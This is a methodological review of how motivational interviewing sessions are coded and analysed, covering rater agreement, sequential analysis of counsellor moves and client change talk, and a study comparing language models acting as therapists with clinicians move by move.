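Trainers teach a longer sequence called elicit–provide–elicit, essentially the Ask–Offer–Ask pattern that Lundahl and Burke recommend. MITI raters typically code each part separately, the first as a question, the second as giving information and the third as seeking collaboration if the counsellor is genuinely trying to share power. A counsellor who lectures first and asks both questions afterwards can get the same three tallies. The manual's two examples are incomplete, since the first stops after the information and in the second the clinician asks about "this information" without having given any.

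A researcher could search MISC or SCOPE codes for a question, then information, then another question. The search would also find coincidental matches, such as a question about the weekend followed by facts about the liver. The codes show what each utterance did, but the pattern also requires all three parts to be about the same thing.

The four tasks of a session (engaging, focusing, evoking and planning) are even harder to recover. Moyers and colleagues intend the MITI to evaluate all four, but raters don't mark where each begins and ends, and a random 20 minutes may contain only one or two of them. They warn that an interview devoted to engaging and focusing will score lower because it lacks evoking. By the same logic, a segment from early in a good session could score lower than a later one. They treat engaging as the foundation for the other tasks, but they express this by setting a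 higher "fair" threshold for the relational score than for the technical one, which rewards more engagement whenever it happens.

MISC and SCOPE raters use the code "structure" for remarks such as "Now I'd like to talk with you about your motivation." The code shows where a counsellor announced a new stage, though many counsellors move on without saying so.

Some trials add their own checklists. In *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use*, raters ticked yes, no or not applicable for each step of the protocol, and the score was the proportion of required steps that the counsellor carried out. A counsellor could therefore get full marks while doing the steps out of order.

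### Whether raters agree

Codes for permission are useful only if two raters would apply them the same way. In *Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors?*, Dunn, Darnell and colleagues (2014) note that rater agreement has varied widely across published studies.

Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, used the MISC 2.5 and had two raters code the same 12 sessions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was respectable, with a kappa of 0.77 for consistent counsellor moves, 0.69 for change talk and 0.65 for sustain talk. But they give no separate figure for advice with permission. A typical session had about 62 consistent moves, so the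 raters could have disagreed about every piece of permitted advice without much effect on the kappa for consistent moves.

Their results also show why rare codes are hard to assess. The raters agreed on 97 per cent of decisions about sustain talk, yet kappa was only 0.65. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 90 per cent agreement, as happens when raters use a code for only one utterance in 20. Advice without permission may be much rarer. Suppose two raters each find two instances among 200 utterances, but only one is the same. They agree on 99 per cent of the utterances, and kappa is about 0.5. If they had agreed on both instances, kappa would be 1, so for a code this rare, kappa is a poor measure of how well raters apply the rule.

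Grouping rare codes gives raters more behaviours to compare, but their agreement can still be poor. *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention assessed from recordings* reports agreement between two raters who scored the same consultations, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was 0.81 for adherent behaviours but 0.37 for non-adherent ones, which include unrequested advice. One rater counted an average of 8.2 non-adherent behaviours per recording and the other 4.8. The uncertainty range for the 0.37 ran from below zero to 0.74, so the raters may have agreed reasonably well or hardly at all.

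### Do global ratings pick up order informally?

A rater who has heard 20 minutes of conversation may well mark a counsellor down for advising too soon, even if the tallies don't show when the advice came. Moyers and colleagues encourage such judgements in several places. They suggest a lower partnership rating for a clinician who asks permission and then carries on without waiting for an answer. On the scale for encouraging change talk, one example of middling practice is a clinician who weighs the pros and cons of change equally after the client has begun to favour it. The same exercise earlier in the session might not count against the clinician.

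They also discuss a training tape in which the counsellor's first 12 responses seem to acknowledge sustain talk, which then increases. After building a partnership, the counsellor softens it well. They tell raters to judge the session as a whole and to consider the "pattern and momentum" of the client's language. A rater following this advice should give a lower rating to a session that began well and then slid into sustain talk than to this one, even if the totals were the same.

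There is little evidence that raters do this. *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils* says the counts affect the global ratings but have no direct correlation with them. Order could therefore influence the ratings, but so could tone of voice or a rater's general liking for the counsellor. A direct test would be to give raters transcripts of the same session with the turns in different orders, as Feng did with advice, and compare their ratings.

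Such a test would need many raters, because global ratings are often the least reliable part of the scale. In the Camden study, agreement was 0.34 for drawing out the client's own motivation and 0.37 for collaboration, and the ratings for supporting autonomy were too inconsistent to produce a usable figure. Hogan and colleagues found agreement of 0.53 for a combined rating of collaboration, autonomy and drawing out motivation. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* dropped all five global ratings because agreement on them was so low, and judged the sessions on behaviour counts alone.

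## What follows what in motivational interviewing sessions

Once raters have coded a session in order, researchers can count what clients say straight after each kind of counsellor move. Studies using this method, called sequential analysis, have found that quite different groups of clients tend to stay on whichever side of the argument the counsellor has just raised. But most studies cover only one counsellor move and the client's next remark, so they provide little evidence on whether a counsellor should reflect before questioning or ask before advising.

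### From codes to an odds ratio

Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016) published enough figures in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk* for a reader to redo the calculation. They coded 29,673 utterances from 92 sessions with college students who had to attend counselling after an alcohol-related incident. One code, affirmation, means saying something positive about the client, such as "You're a very resourceful person."

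To see whether affirmations prompt change talk, the researchers take the 10,533 pairs of neighbouring utterances in which the therapist speaks and the client replies. They sort these pairs by the therapist's move and the client's reply.

| | Change talk | Any other reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an affirmation | 57 | 87 | 144 |
| After any other therapist move | 3,120 | 7,269 | 10,389 |
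| Total | 3,177 | 7,356 | 10,533 |

Change talk followed 57 of the 144 affirmations, a transition probability of 40 per cent. This means little by itself, because the students produced plenty of change talk whatever the therapist did. It made up 3,177 of the 10,533 replies, or 30.2 per cent. If affirmations made no difference, change talk would follow about 30.2 per cent of them, giving an expected count of 43.4. The observed count is about 14 higher.

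The odds ratio compares affirmations with all other moves. After an affirmation, the odds of change talk are 57 to 87, or 0.66. After anything else, they are 3,120 to 7,269, or 0.43. Dividing 0.66 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of 1.53, where 1 would mean no association. The probability of change talk is 40 per cent after an affirmation and 30 per cent after other moves, so change talk is about a third more likely after an affirmation, not 53 per cent more likely.

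In *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026) coded 35 sessions with four people who had a mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning and were in treatment for alcohol or cannabis use. One category of therapist moves combined affirming, supporting, emphasizing the client's control, asking permission and advising with permission. Change talk followed these moves about as often as expected (44 times against an expected 43, an odds ratio of 1.02). The transition probability was 11 per cent, roughly the same as for all the therapists' moves together.

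The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.40, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. But sustain talk followed the same moves only 13 times, against an expected 25.

Both studies pool the utterances from all their sessions and treat each one as separate evidence. In the study by Gosens and colleagues, nearly 12,000 client replies come from four people. The confidence intervals account for the number of replies but not the small number of people, so they are probably too narrow for generalizing to other clients.

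### Affirmations, reflections and questions

The students' therapists used some moves far more often than others, and some moves were much more likely to end the therapist's turn.

| Therapist's move | Times used | Client spoke next | Change talk next | Sustain talk next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 1,856 | 1,827 | 41% | 20% |
| Affirmation | 591 | 144 | 40% | 5% |
| Simple reflection | 2,805 | 2,135 | 37% | 16% |
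| Complex reflection | 2,149 | 1,593 | 37% | 16% |
| Closed question | 2,926 | 2,697 | 23% | 7% |
| Giving information | 3,540 | 1,475 | 15% | 6% |
| All moves, including rarer ones | 16,540 | 10,533 | 30% | 12% |

The percentages are shares of the occasions when the client spoke next. Clients voiced more change talk and more sustain talk than average after open questions and both kinds of reflection, and less of both after closed questions and information. Simple reflections did as well as complex ones, so Apodaca and colleagues suggested that trainers might spend less time on complex reflections, which are harder to learn.

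Affirmation was the only move followed by both more change talk and less sustain talk. But this result comes from only a quarter of the affirmations. After most of the other 447, the therapist kept talking, so the result applies only to affirmations that ended a turn. It is also statistically weaker than the others. The researchers tested 21 transitions between individual moves and replies, and a standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.0024. The two p-values for affirmation are 0.013 and 0.012, whereas those for questions, reflections and information are all below 0.001.

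A larger study, *Therapist and Client Discussions of Drinking and Coping* (Magill, Walthers and colleagues, 2016), offers some support. It analysed 104,852 transitions from 484 sessions of three alcohol treatments, only one of which was based on motivational interviewing. Affirming, which was grouped with empathizing and emphasizing the client's control, went with more change talk and less sustain talk about drinking. Exploring the client's views went with more of both kinds of talk, and teaching went with less of both, much as in the student sessions.

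The plan for the student sessions may account for part of the pattern. Therapists reviewed the incident, explored the pros and cons of drinking, discussed friends and family, presented a feedback report, asked the student to imagine the future and, if the student was interested, made a plan. A therapist who asks what someone enjoys about drinking will naturally hear sustain talk, and one who is going through a feedback report will give a lot of information and hear a lot of neutral replies. A different plan could have produced different figures in the table for the same moves.

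The data are too sparse to show whether advice provokes resistance. Raters found only 66 pieces of advice in the 92 sessions, 18 given with permission and 48 without. Those 48 were among 69 moves inconsistent with motivational interviewing, and a client spoke directly after only 21 of the 69. Change talk followed six times, against an expected 6.3. The printed odds ratio of 0.09 must be a misprint, because it lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.36 to 2.39. The counts give about 0.93.

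### Which side the counsellor raises

The coding system used for the student sessions put all open questions in one category. "What worries you about your drinking?" and "What do you like about it?" got the same code, although they invite opposite answers. Later studies separated questions and reflections by whether they pointed toward or away from change.

*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* (Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues, 2021) reports on 109 coded telephone sessions with 24 heart patients. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020) reports on 66 coded sessions with 14 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had relapsed after not taking their medication as prescribed. The table compares these results with those for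 the four clients with intellectual disabilities.

| Therapist's move and client's reply | Smoking | Schizophrenia | Intellectual disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection about changing, then change talk | 76% | 74% | 37% |
| Question about changing, then change talk | 66% | 69% | 52% |
| Reflection about not changing, then sustain talk | 58% | 67% | 31% |
| Question about not changing, then sustain talk | 58% | 58% | 46% |
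| Affirming and similar moves, then change talk | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Inconsistent moves, then change talk | 37% | 7% | 8% |

The direction of a question makes a large difference to what follows. In the smoking study, change talk followed 66 per cent of questions about quitting but only 12 per cent of questions about continuing to smoke. An average across all questions would depend mainly on how many of each kind the coach asked. This helps explain why open questions and reflections seemed to encourage both kinds of talk among the students. Apodaca and colleagues suggest that the direction of a question or reflection determines the kind of talk that follows.

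The last two rows are stranger, because in the smoking study change talk followed inconsistent moves, such as confronting and warning, almost twice as often as it followed affirming and similar moves. Change talk followed about 31 per cent of all the coaches' moves. The rate was well below this average after affirming and similar moves, but was not significantly different from it after inconsistent moves.

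The person's next remark may reflect the topic of conversation rather than the quality of the coach's move. The affirming group includes requests for permission, which people naturally answer with "sure", and raters code that reply as neutral, while a warning about smoking keeps the conversation on smoking. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that coaches should confront people more.

The same problem affects the moves that look most successful. In one exchange that Gosens and colleagues quote, the therapist tells a client that she wants to stop smoking weed completely, and the client says "Yes." Raters counted this as change talk. She may have meant it, or she may have agreed out of politeness. In the schizophrenia study, Dobber and colleagues describe therapists getting poor-quality change talk with leading questions, such as asking a patient to agree that he was sleeping well on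 his medication.

### What the client had already said

A counselor normally reflects change talk after the client has voiced some. If people tend to keep talking in the same way, more change talk will follow whether or not the reflection helps.

Suppose a client has a 60 per cent chance of voicing change talk if their previous reply was change talk, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. Nothing the therapist says affects either figure. Over 1,000 replies, about 200 will be change talk. The therapist reflects half of these, and change talk follows 60 of the 100 reflections. Since change talk makes up 20 per cent of replies overall, the expected count is 20.

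The odds of change talk are 60 to 40 after a reflection and 140 to 760 after the other 900 moves. The odds ratio is therefore 8.1, even though the reflections had no effect. The real odds ratio that Gosens and colleagues report for reflections of change talk is 5.92, so momentum alone could in principle produce an association of that size.

The remedy is to compare reflections only with other moves that the therapist made after change talk. In the example, change talk follows 60 per cent of these reflections and 60 per cent of the other moves, so the apparent effect disappears. The published transition tables for the students, smokers, patients with schizophrenia and clients with intellectual disabilities start with the therapist's move and leave out what the client said before it, so they don't make this comparison.

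This problem affects questions less, because a therapist can ask about the benefits of quitting after any kind of remark. The high figures for questions probably reflect a real effect, but an unsurprising one, since people usually answer the question they are asked. A man who can name a benefit of drinking less may still have no intention of cutting down.

In *Responsiveness in psychotherapy*, Stiles and colleagues describe the more general difficulty that therapists and clients respond to each other, so influence runs in both directions. A therapist may confront a client because the client is arguing, and the client may then keep arguing. Counting the sustain talk that follows would attribute some of it to the confrontation when it would have happened anyway.

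Differences between clients can mislead in the same way. Student sessions contained from 0 to 32 affirmations. If therapists found more to praise in students who were already cutting down, most affirmations would come from sessions with a lot of change talk. Pooling the sessions would then link affirmations with change talk even if no affirmation prompted any. Comparing each student's replies only with that student's other replies would remove this problem, though not the effect of momentum.

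### From talk to behaviour

Change talk is a useful measure of good counselling only if it is related to later behaviour. *Toward a theory of motivational interviewing* (2009) proposes that a therapist's training affects what therapist and client say in sessions, which in turn affects what happens after treatment.

Moyers and colleagues tested part of the chain in 2009 using recordings from Project MATCH, a large US trial of alcohol treatments. According to CASAA's *Project PREMIR*, a summary of the research, the team coded 118 tapes with SCOPE. Therapist moves consistent with motivational interviewing were associated with more change talk. More change talk was associated with more days of abstinence at the end of treatment, although it explained only a small part of the variation in drinking. Magill and colleagues add that more change talk in the first session predicted fewer drinks per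 week by the fifth week.

Other studies have found only limited support for a link from change talk to behaviour. *How does brief motivational intervention work?* (Gaume, Bertholet and colleagues, 2012) reports that young Swiss men voiced more change talk when counsellors used more moves consistent with motivational interviewing, but that change talk as a whole did not predict their drinking six months later. Only one type of change talk predicted it, a combination of statements about wanting, needing and being able to change.

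Sustain talk has a better record than change talk of predicting outcomes. Apodaca and colleagues acknowledge that in an earlier analysis of the same 92 students, sustain talk predicted heavier drinking or more problems later, while change talk predicted neither. Magill and colleagues summarize a meta-analysis of 12 studies that linked more frequent sustain talk to worse outcomes and a combined measure of both kinds of talk to better ones. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study by Baer and colleagues of homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. They seldom said that they didn't want to change or couldn't, but those who did were much less likely to abstain over the next three months.

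Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, took more care than most to measure possible causes before their effects. They rated the skills of lay counsellors in Goa in the first session, counted change talk and sustain talk from 50 male drinkers in the second, and measured drinking three months after the men joined the trial. Men whose counsellors had better general skills, such as warmth and empathy, voiced less sustain talk, and men who voiced less sustain talk later drank less. Change talk did not predict drinking. An earlier decision to cut down could still explain these links, because a man who had made one might argue less, drink less and be easier to treat with warmth.

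The ranking of therapist moves changes if avoiding sustain talk matters more than producing change talk. One way to account for both is to measure change talk as a share of change talk and sustain talk combined. Among the students, this share was 88 per cent after affirmations, 76 per cent after closed questions, 72 per cent after information, about 70 per cent after reflections and 67 per cent after open questions. Open questions therefore drop from first place to last, and closed questions move above reflections.

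This isn't a good reason to ask more closed questions. Students mostly answered them with neither change talk nor sustain talk, and a client may need to talk through what they like about drinking before giving it up. But anyone who scores a move by the client's next remark has to decide how to weigh change talk against sustain talk, and that decision can reverse the result.

### Two steps ahead

None of the figures so far measures the order of a therapist's own moves. If a therapist reflects, asks an open question and then stops, the analysis counts the client's reply as a response to the question and omits the reflection, because the client didn't speak directly after it. If the client speaks between the reflection and the question, the analysis counts two separate pairs and loses the connection between them. Therapists who always reflect first could therefore produce the same transition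 table as therapists who always question first.

In *Therapist–Client Interactions in Motivational Interviewing*, Brown, Masterson and colleagues (2018) coded 20 sessions from a UK alcohol treatment trial, all with clients who had become readier to change. They examined the first client utterance after each therapist move (lag one) and the second (lag two). They also separated preparatory talk, such as reasons for changing, from commitment.

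At lag one, preparatory talk was more common than expected after open questions (51 per cent) and complex reflections (42 per cent), but strong commitment was not significantly more common after any move. At lag two, strong commitment was significantly more common after complex reflections. Brown and colleagues suggest that clients need time to process complex reflections, so they think aloud first and commit afterwards.

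The figures only weakly support the idea of a delay. Strong commitment followed 4 per cent of complex reflections at both lag one and lag two, while the rate after affirmations, requests for permission and similar moves fell from 5 per cent to almost zero. Complex reflections therefore compared better at lag two only because the rate after the other moves fell. The counts are also small, since 4 per cent of the 813 complex reflections is about 33.

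A second analysis found that sessions with more complex reflections contained more strong commitment. But it used five types of therapist move as predictors with only 20 data points, one for each session. It also used totals, which don't depend on order.

Lag two also doesn't show what happens when one therapist move follows another. If a therapist reflects, the client replies, the therapist asks a question and the client then commits to stopping, the reflection gets credit at lag two whatever the therapist said in between. To study order, the researchers would have to compare reflections followed by questions with reflections followed by something else. They do warn that complex reflections might produce commitment only because of what came before them in the session.

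Dividing a session into stages gives more direct evidence on timing. In *Within-session changes in therapist and client behaviors*, Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013) split 174 sessions with heavy-drinking young Swiss men into thirds. They compared men who reduced their drinking by more than the control group's average with those who did not. Inconsistent moves early in the session were associated with poor outcomes, and an increase in complex reflections over the session was associated with good ones. The timing of consistent moves overall, open questions, and reflections relative to questions made no detectable difference.

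The finding on early inconsistent moves fits counselling teachers' advice not to push too soon. But the men weren't seeking treatment, and those who arrived determined to keep drinking may have provoked more warnings and arguments in the first few minutes. The study therefore shows that the position of a move can provide information that a total count leaves out, but not that moving the same warning to the end would have helped.

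There is also reason to look at sequences longer than two steps. Researchers in the smoking and schizophrenia studies searched the transcripts for signs that patients were arguing themselves into changing or becoming more motivated or confident, and found them in 12 of the 24 smokers and 6 of the 14 patients with schizophrenia. In the schizophrenia study, Dobber and colleagues report that these signs usually came after a long series of exchanges, and that therapists had more success when individual moves formed part of a wider strategy. This is a judgement from reading transcripts, but it suggests that one-step counts may miss the effect.

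Researchers could learn more about reflecting before questioning from recordings they have already coded. In the student sessions, clients replied directly to 1,827 open questions, and about 35 per cent of all replies came after a reflection. If therapists chose their moves at random, roughly 650 of those questions would have followed a reflection and the client's reply to it. That is enough to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points in change talk, although the smallest detectable difference would really be larger because replies from the same student are similar. The comparison would also have to match questions by direction and by what the client had just said. The same sessions contain only 66 pieces of advice, too few to test asking before advising in this way.

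Even a careful comparison of this kind would not show why the therapist chose one order or the other. Random assignment would solve that problem, as it did in Feng's experiment with written conversations. Trials can randomize features of these interviews. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language*, for example, compares two media for interviews about cannabis. To test order, researchers would need to keep the medium the same and tell some therapists to reflect before asking their main questions and others to ask first. Both groups would need to use about the same number of each move.

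## Comparing language models with therapists, move by move

The studies of motivational interviewing mostly stopped at the client's next remark, so they didn't examine the order of the therapist's own moves. Baldo and colleagues followed therapists and language models from one turn to the next. Their clearest results are about frequency. Models that took over a real session asked far more questions than the clinicians had, and models that led their own sessions hardly ever started a practical exercise. The evidence on order is thinner, but it suggests that models make plans throughout a session, while clinicians sometimes go a long time without making one.

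### Ten moves, five psychologists and a model judge

Baldo and colleagues developed their ten moves with licensed psychologists, starting from an inventory of 60 things that therapists of different schools do. *Inquiry* is asking in order to understand. *Shared understanding* covers reflections, validation and brief signs of listening such as "mm-hm". *Interpreting* is adding the therapist's own idea of what lies behind a problem, and *challenging* is testing a belief or pointing out a contradiction. *Supporting change* is building motivation, and *psychoeducation* is explaining something general, such as how avoidance keeps fear going. *Goal setting* is deciding what to work on, *action planning* is choosing a step to try, and *skill building* is practising a technique during the conversation. *Process alignment* is checking how the conversation itself is going.

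The human transcripts came from a licensed academic collection that mixes real therapy with training demonstrations. The researchers chose 19, all from cognitive behavioural therapy or closely related therapies. Five psychologists who had not helped design the list independently labelled 868 therapist turns.

Since a turn can contain several moves, two psychologists may partly agree. The researchers measured overlap as the number of moves both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one psychologist labels a turn as inquiry and another labels it as inquiry and shared understanding, the overlap is 1/2 and so is the disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha then compares the average disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

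α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Average agreement across the ten pairs of psychologists was 0.627, so they disagreed about 37 per cent as much as chance would predict. The model judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled each turn five times and kept the majority answer. Its average agreement with the psychologists was 0.644. A majority of five readings is steadier than one person's single reading, so this small lead doesn't mean that the judge is better at recognizing therapy.

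Agreement depended heavily on the move. Among the psychologists, it was 0.71 for inquiry and 0.65 for shared understanding, but 0.34 for challenging and 0.19 for supporting change. This limits which rules about order anyone could check with these labels. Raters agree fairly well on both moves in "ask before planning", but they barely agree on one of the moves in "build motivation before planning".

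### Continuing a session and leading one

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra in two settings. In the first, they gave a model a real session up to one of the clinician's turns, and the model wrote that turn. They then replaced the model's turn with the clinician's actual words and went on to the next one. In the second, the model led a whole session with another model, which played a client based on one of 40 invented profiles.

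The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which used a GLM model as the judge. That judge agreed with the psychologists less well (0.592), but the later version describes the same broad pattern. The researchers tried the tools as a remedy.

| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing | Continuing, with tools | Models leading | Leading, with tools |
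|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 18.8 | 59.8 | 48.0 | 38.7 | 33.8 |
| Shared understanding | 52.7 | 21.5 | 34.2 | 41.0 | 42.9 |
| Skill building | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Action planning | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Supporting change | 4.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Interpreting | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| Goal setting | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
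| Challenging | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| Process alignment | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

When models continued a human session, 60 per cent of their turns contained questions, three times the clinicians' rate. In one example, a client whose marriage has just ended describes feeling very low and anxious. The clinician suggests starting with the depression and checks that the client agrees. Of the models' 16 replies, 14 consisted only of questions, such as how long ago the divorce happened.

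The 60 per cent figure comes from a setup in which the researchers replaced each question a model asked with the clinician's own turn. The model's earlier questions were therefore missing from the conversation, as they wouldn't be if someone were actually talking to it. When the models led and their earlier questions stayed in the conversation, inquiry fell to 39 per cent and shared understanding nearly doubled.

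Two features of the experiment probably enlarge the gap between models and clinicians. First, the researchers prompted the models to do one thing per turn, in at most two sentences, and told them that a single question with no preamble was a valid turn. A model that follows these instructions can't reflect and then ask in the same reply, and is explicitly allowed to skip the reflection. Second, the clinicians spoke, while the models wrote. A clinician who murmurs "right" while a client talks may earn a label for shared understanding, but a model has little reason to send a message that says only "right".

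Skill building shows how similar frequencies can hide a difference in order. Models continuing a session used it in 10.0 per cent of turns, close to the clinicians' 9.4 per cent, but models leading a session used it in only 0.5 per cent. Baldo and colleagues explain that an exercise usually takes several turns, and that the models continued exercises a clinician had begun but seldom began their own. In a ten-turn breathing exercise, for example, a model that never starts exercises could still match the clinician on the nine turns after the first.

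The models also interpreted and challenged much more when they led. However, the client was now a model and the session was typed, so removing the human context was not the only change. The psychologists found these transcripts harder to label, and their average agreement was 0.522 for sessions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 led without tools.

### What the transitions and timelines show

Baldo and colleagues made transition matrices, grids in which each row is a move in the therapist's previous turn and each column is a move in the therapist's next one. The matrices can show, for example, how often a plan follows a question. For the human sessions, the researchers could also compare what the clinician and the models did after the same previous move.

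They report that even clinicians typically repeated the move from their previous turn, and they take this as further evidence that the preceding context strongly shapes what the models do. But common moves often repeat by chance. Shared understanding would do so about 53 per cent of the time and skill building only 9 per cent, so frequent repetition of skill building would be much better evidence of order. Even then, some of the repetition would come from the coding rules, under which raters apply the skill-building label throughout an exercise.

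The researchers also plotted how often each move occurred as a session went on. In both human-led and model-led sessions, goal setting was concentrated near the start and inquiry became less common over time. Supporting change rose much more steeply when models led, and the gap eventually reached 15 to 20 percentage points. The size of that gap is uncertain because the psychologists agreed least on this move.

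Models that led sessions planned slightly more often than clinicians, in 6.9 per cent of turns compared with 5.2 per cent. Baldo and colleagues say that the models returned to planning every few turns, whereas human therapists approached it more gradually. In one human session, the therapist proposed a step 42 per cent of the way through, spent about 55 turns mainly asking questions, and planned again at 86 per cent. In a session it led, Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned at 38, 48, 52, 70, 82 and 88 per cent.

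The simulated client may account for some of this difference. The researchers told it to raise at least four topics and spend at least 10 to 12 exchanges on each, so a therapist who makes a sensible plan for each topic will plan several times. They also told it to respond to any suggestion with questions and doubts over several messages, which gives the therapist reason to keep revising the plan. A human client who brought one problem to a 50-minute appointment would give the therapist less reason to make several plans or keep revising them.

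A timeline averaged over many sessions also can't show which move came first within each session. In half of a helper's sessions, for example, a question might come 20 per cent of the way through and advice at 40 per cent. In the other half, the question might come at 60 per cent and the advice at 80 per cent, so the helper always asks first. If the advice times were swapped between the two groups, the averaged timeline would be identical, but half the sessions would have advice at 40 per cent and the question at 60 per cent.

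### Offering each move as a tool

Baldo and colleagues tried to bring the models closer to the clinicians without retraining them. They turned each move into a tool, a function that the model can call, and required the model to call at least one before every reply. For example, to call the tool for shared understanding, the model had to fill in a short summary of what the client had expressed. The tool then returned guidance on how to write that kind of turn.

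According to the researchers, this roughly halved the average gap between the models' move rates and the clinicians'. Putting the same list of moves in the prompt had little effect, probably because a model can read a list and still write what it would have written anyway, whereas the tool makes it choose a move first. But the tool also requires a summary and provides advice at the moment of writing. Testing a tool that only recorded the choice would help show how much the choice itself matters.

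The researchers also checked whether models chose the same move as the clinician at the same point. A model succeeded if any of its four attempts matched a move that at least three of the five psychologists had identified in the clinician's turn. Models succeeded 63 per cent of the time with the tools and 55 per cent without them. When only one psychologist had to have identified the move, the rates were 73 and 66 per cent. The earlier version of the paper had similar results (62 against 53 per cent, and 72 against 65). Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the success rate by up to 17.4 percentage points, but a client would receive only one reply.

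These percentages look less impressive beside a crude baseline. In the table of move rates, inquiry and shared understanding total 71.5 per cent of clinicians' turns. Some turns contained both, but clinicians averaged only 1.10 moves per turn, so at least 55 per cent must have contained one or the other. If one shared move counts as a match, a program that always wrote two bare reflections and two bare questions, whatever the client said, would match the clinician between 55 and 72 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because the psychologists' labels may imply somewhat different rates from the judge's, but 63 per cent is not clearly better than the baseline.

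The gain from the tools may not reflect better timing either. With the tools, the share of the models' turns that established shared understanding rose from 22 to 34 per cent. Because this was the clinicians' most common move, using it more often would produce more matches even at random points. The researchers could test this by shuffling each model's moves among the turns of a session and counting the matches that remained. Only matches beyond that number would be evidence of good timing.

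The tools include some advice about order. According to their descriptions, shared understanding should come before interpretation, challenge or planning, and supporting change should come before planning if the client still lacks motivation. Yet models leading a session planned slightly more often with the tools than without them (8.0 against 6.9 per cent of turns). The judge labelled what each turn did without checking whether these conditions had been met, so the results don't show whether the plans came at better moments. Each tool call selects only the next move, unlike systems that plan a sequence in advance.

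### Reflections and questions in other studies

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu and colleagues, 2024) classified what earlier models, based on GPT-4 and Llama 2, did when they acted as therapists. Baldo and colleagues summarize the result as behaviour that often resembled low-quality human therapy. They add that instructions in the prompt changed this behaviour inconsistently, which was one reason they tried tools.

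In *CAMI*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate counsellor for motivational interviewing. The system estimates how ready the client is to change and explores topics that might motivate them. It then selects one or two moves, drafts replies and picks the most coherent one. They tested it and several simpler systems on 38 simulated clients, with five sessions per client.

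Nearly all the systems had a low ratio of reflections to questions. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o made 0.18 reflections per question, and CAMI raised this to 0.56. With Llama 3.1 70B, the plain prompt scored 0.34 and CAMI scored 1.11, the only result above the usual "fair" threshold of 1. Yang and colleagues read the conversations and found that almost every reply raised a question to keep the session going. If the coding rules count reflections and questions at most once each per turn, a counsellor who reflects and then asks a question in every turn cannot score above 1.

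A higher ratio did not bring more success with the simulated clients. CAMI left 53 per cent of them more motivated when it ran on GPT-4o and 51 per cent when it ran on Llama, although the Llama version's ratio was twice as high. The ratio is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what happened to the client, though this result doesn't show that reflections are useless, because the two models differ in many other ways.

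It is also unclear which humans the models should be compared with. Gunal, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Spanish Counseling with MIDAS*, collected 74 Spanish-language motivational interviewing videos from YouTube, some of them demonstrations by professionals and others role-plays by psychology students. Three counsellors labelled 884 questions and 415 reflections.

| Sessions | Reflections per question | Source |
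|---|---|---|
| High-quality human sessions, AnnoMI dataset | 1.28 | Yang and colleagues |
| High-quality human sessions, another English dataset | 0.64 | Gunal and colleagues |
| Spanish demonstrations and role-plays | 0.59 | Gunal and colleagues |
| CAMI on GPT-4o | 0.56 | Yang and colleagues |
| Low-quality human sessions, AnnoMI dataset | 0.34 | Yang and colleagues |

CAMI on GPT-4o has less than half the ratio of reflections to questions of the good AnnoMI counsellors, but almost the same ratio as the Spanish-speaking ones. Whether it seems to ask too many questions therefore depends on which counsellors it is compared with. The Spanish-speaking counsellors' ratio is 0.59 when averaged across sessions, but 0.47 (415/884) when all their reflections are divided by all their questions.

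Gunal and colleagues did not rate the quality of the Spanish sessions. They assumed that people demonstrating the method would mostly do it well, and took the similar ratio in English as a sign of similar proficiency. But both averages fall below the "fair" threshold. Either many respected demonstrations are poor, or the threshold is too strict, or the datasets count questions and reflections differently.

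Dividing shared understanding by inquiry gives a ratio of 2.8 for the clinicians in the therapy transcripts. That number isn't comparable with the others, because shared understanding includes brief acknowledgements and Baldo and colleagues label many questions by another function, such as challenging. The clinicians were also practising a different kind of therapy. A developer could therefore choose a human standard anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 3 and defend it with published data.

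### Whether resembling a clinician should count as success

Baldo and colleagues say that their comparison is descriptive and doesn't define good practice. They measured no outcomes, and they warn that matching clinicians' move rates doesn't show that a model is competent or safe. But they also write that models "drastically over-use probing", and they present a smaller distance from the clinicians as the benefit of their tools. A developer who used that distance as a training score would be treating the clinicians' behavior as the standard for models.

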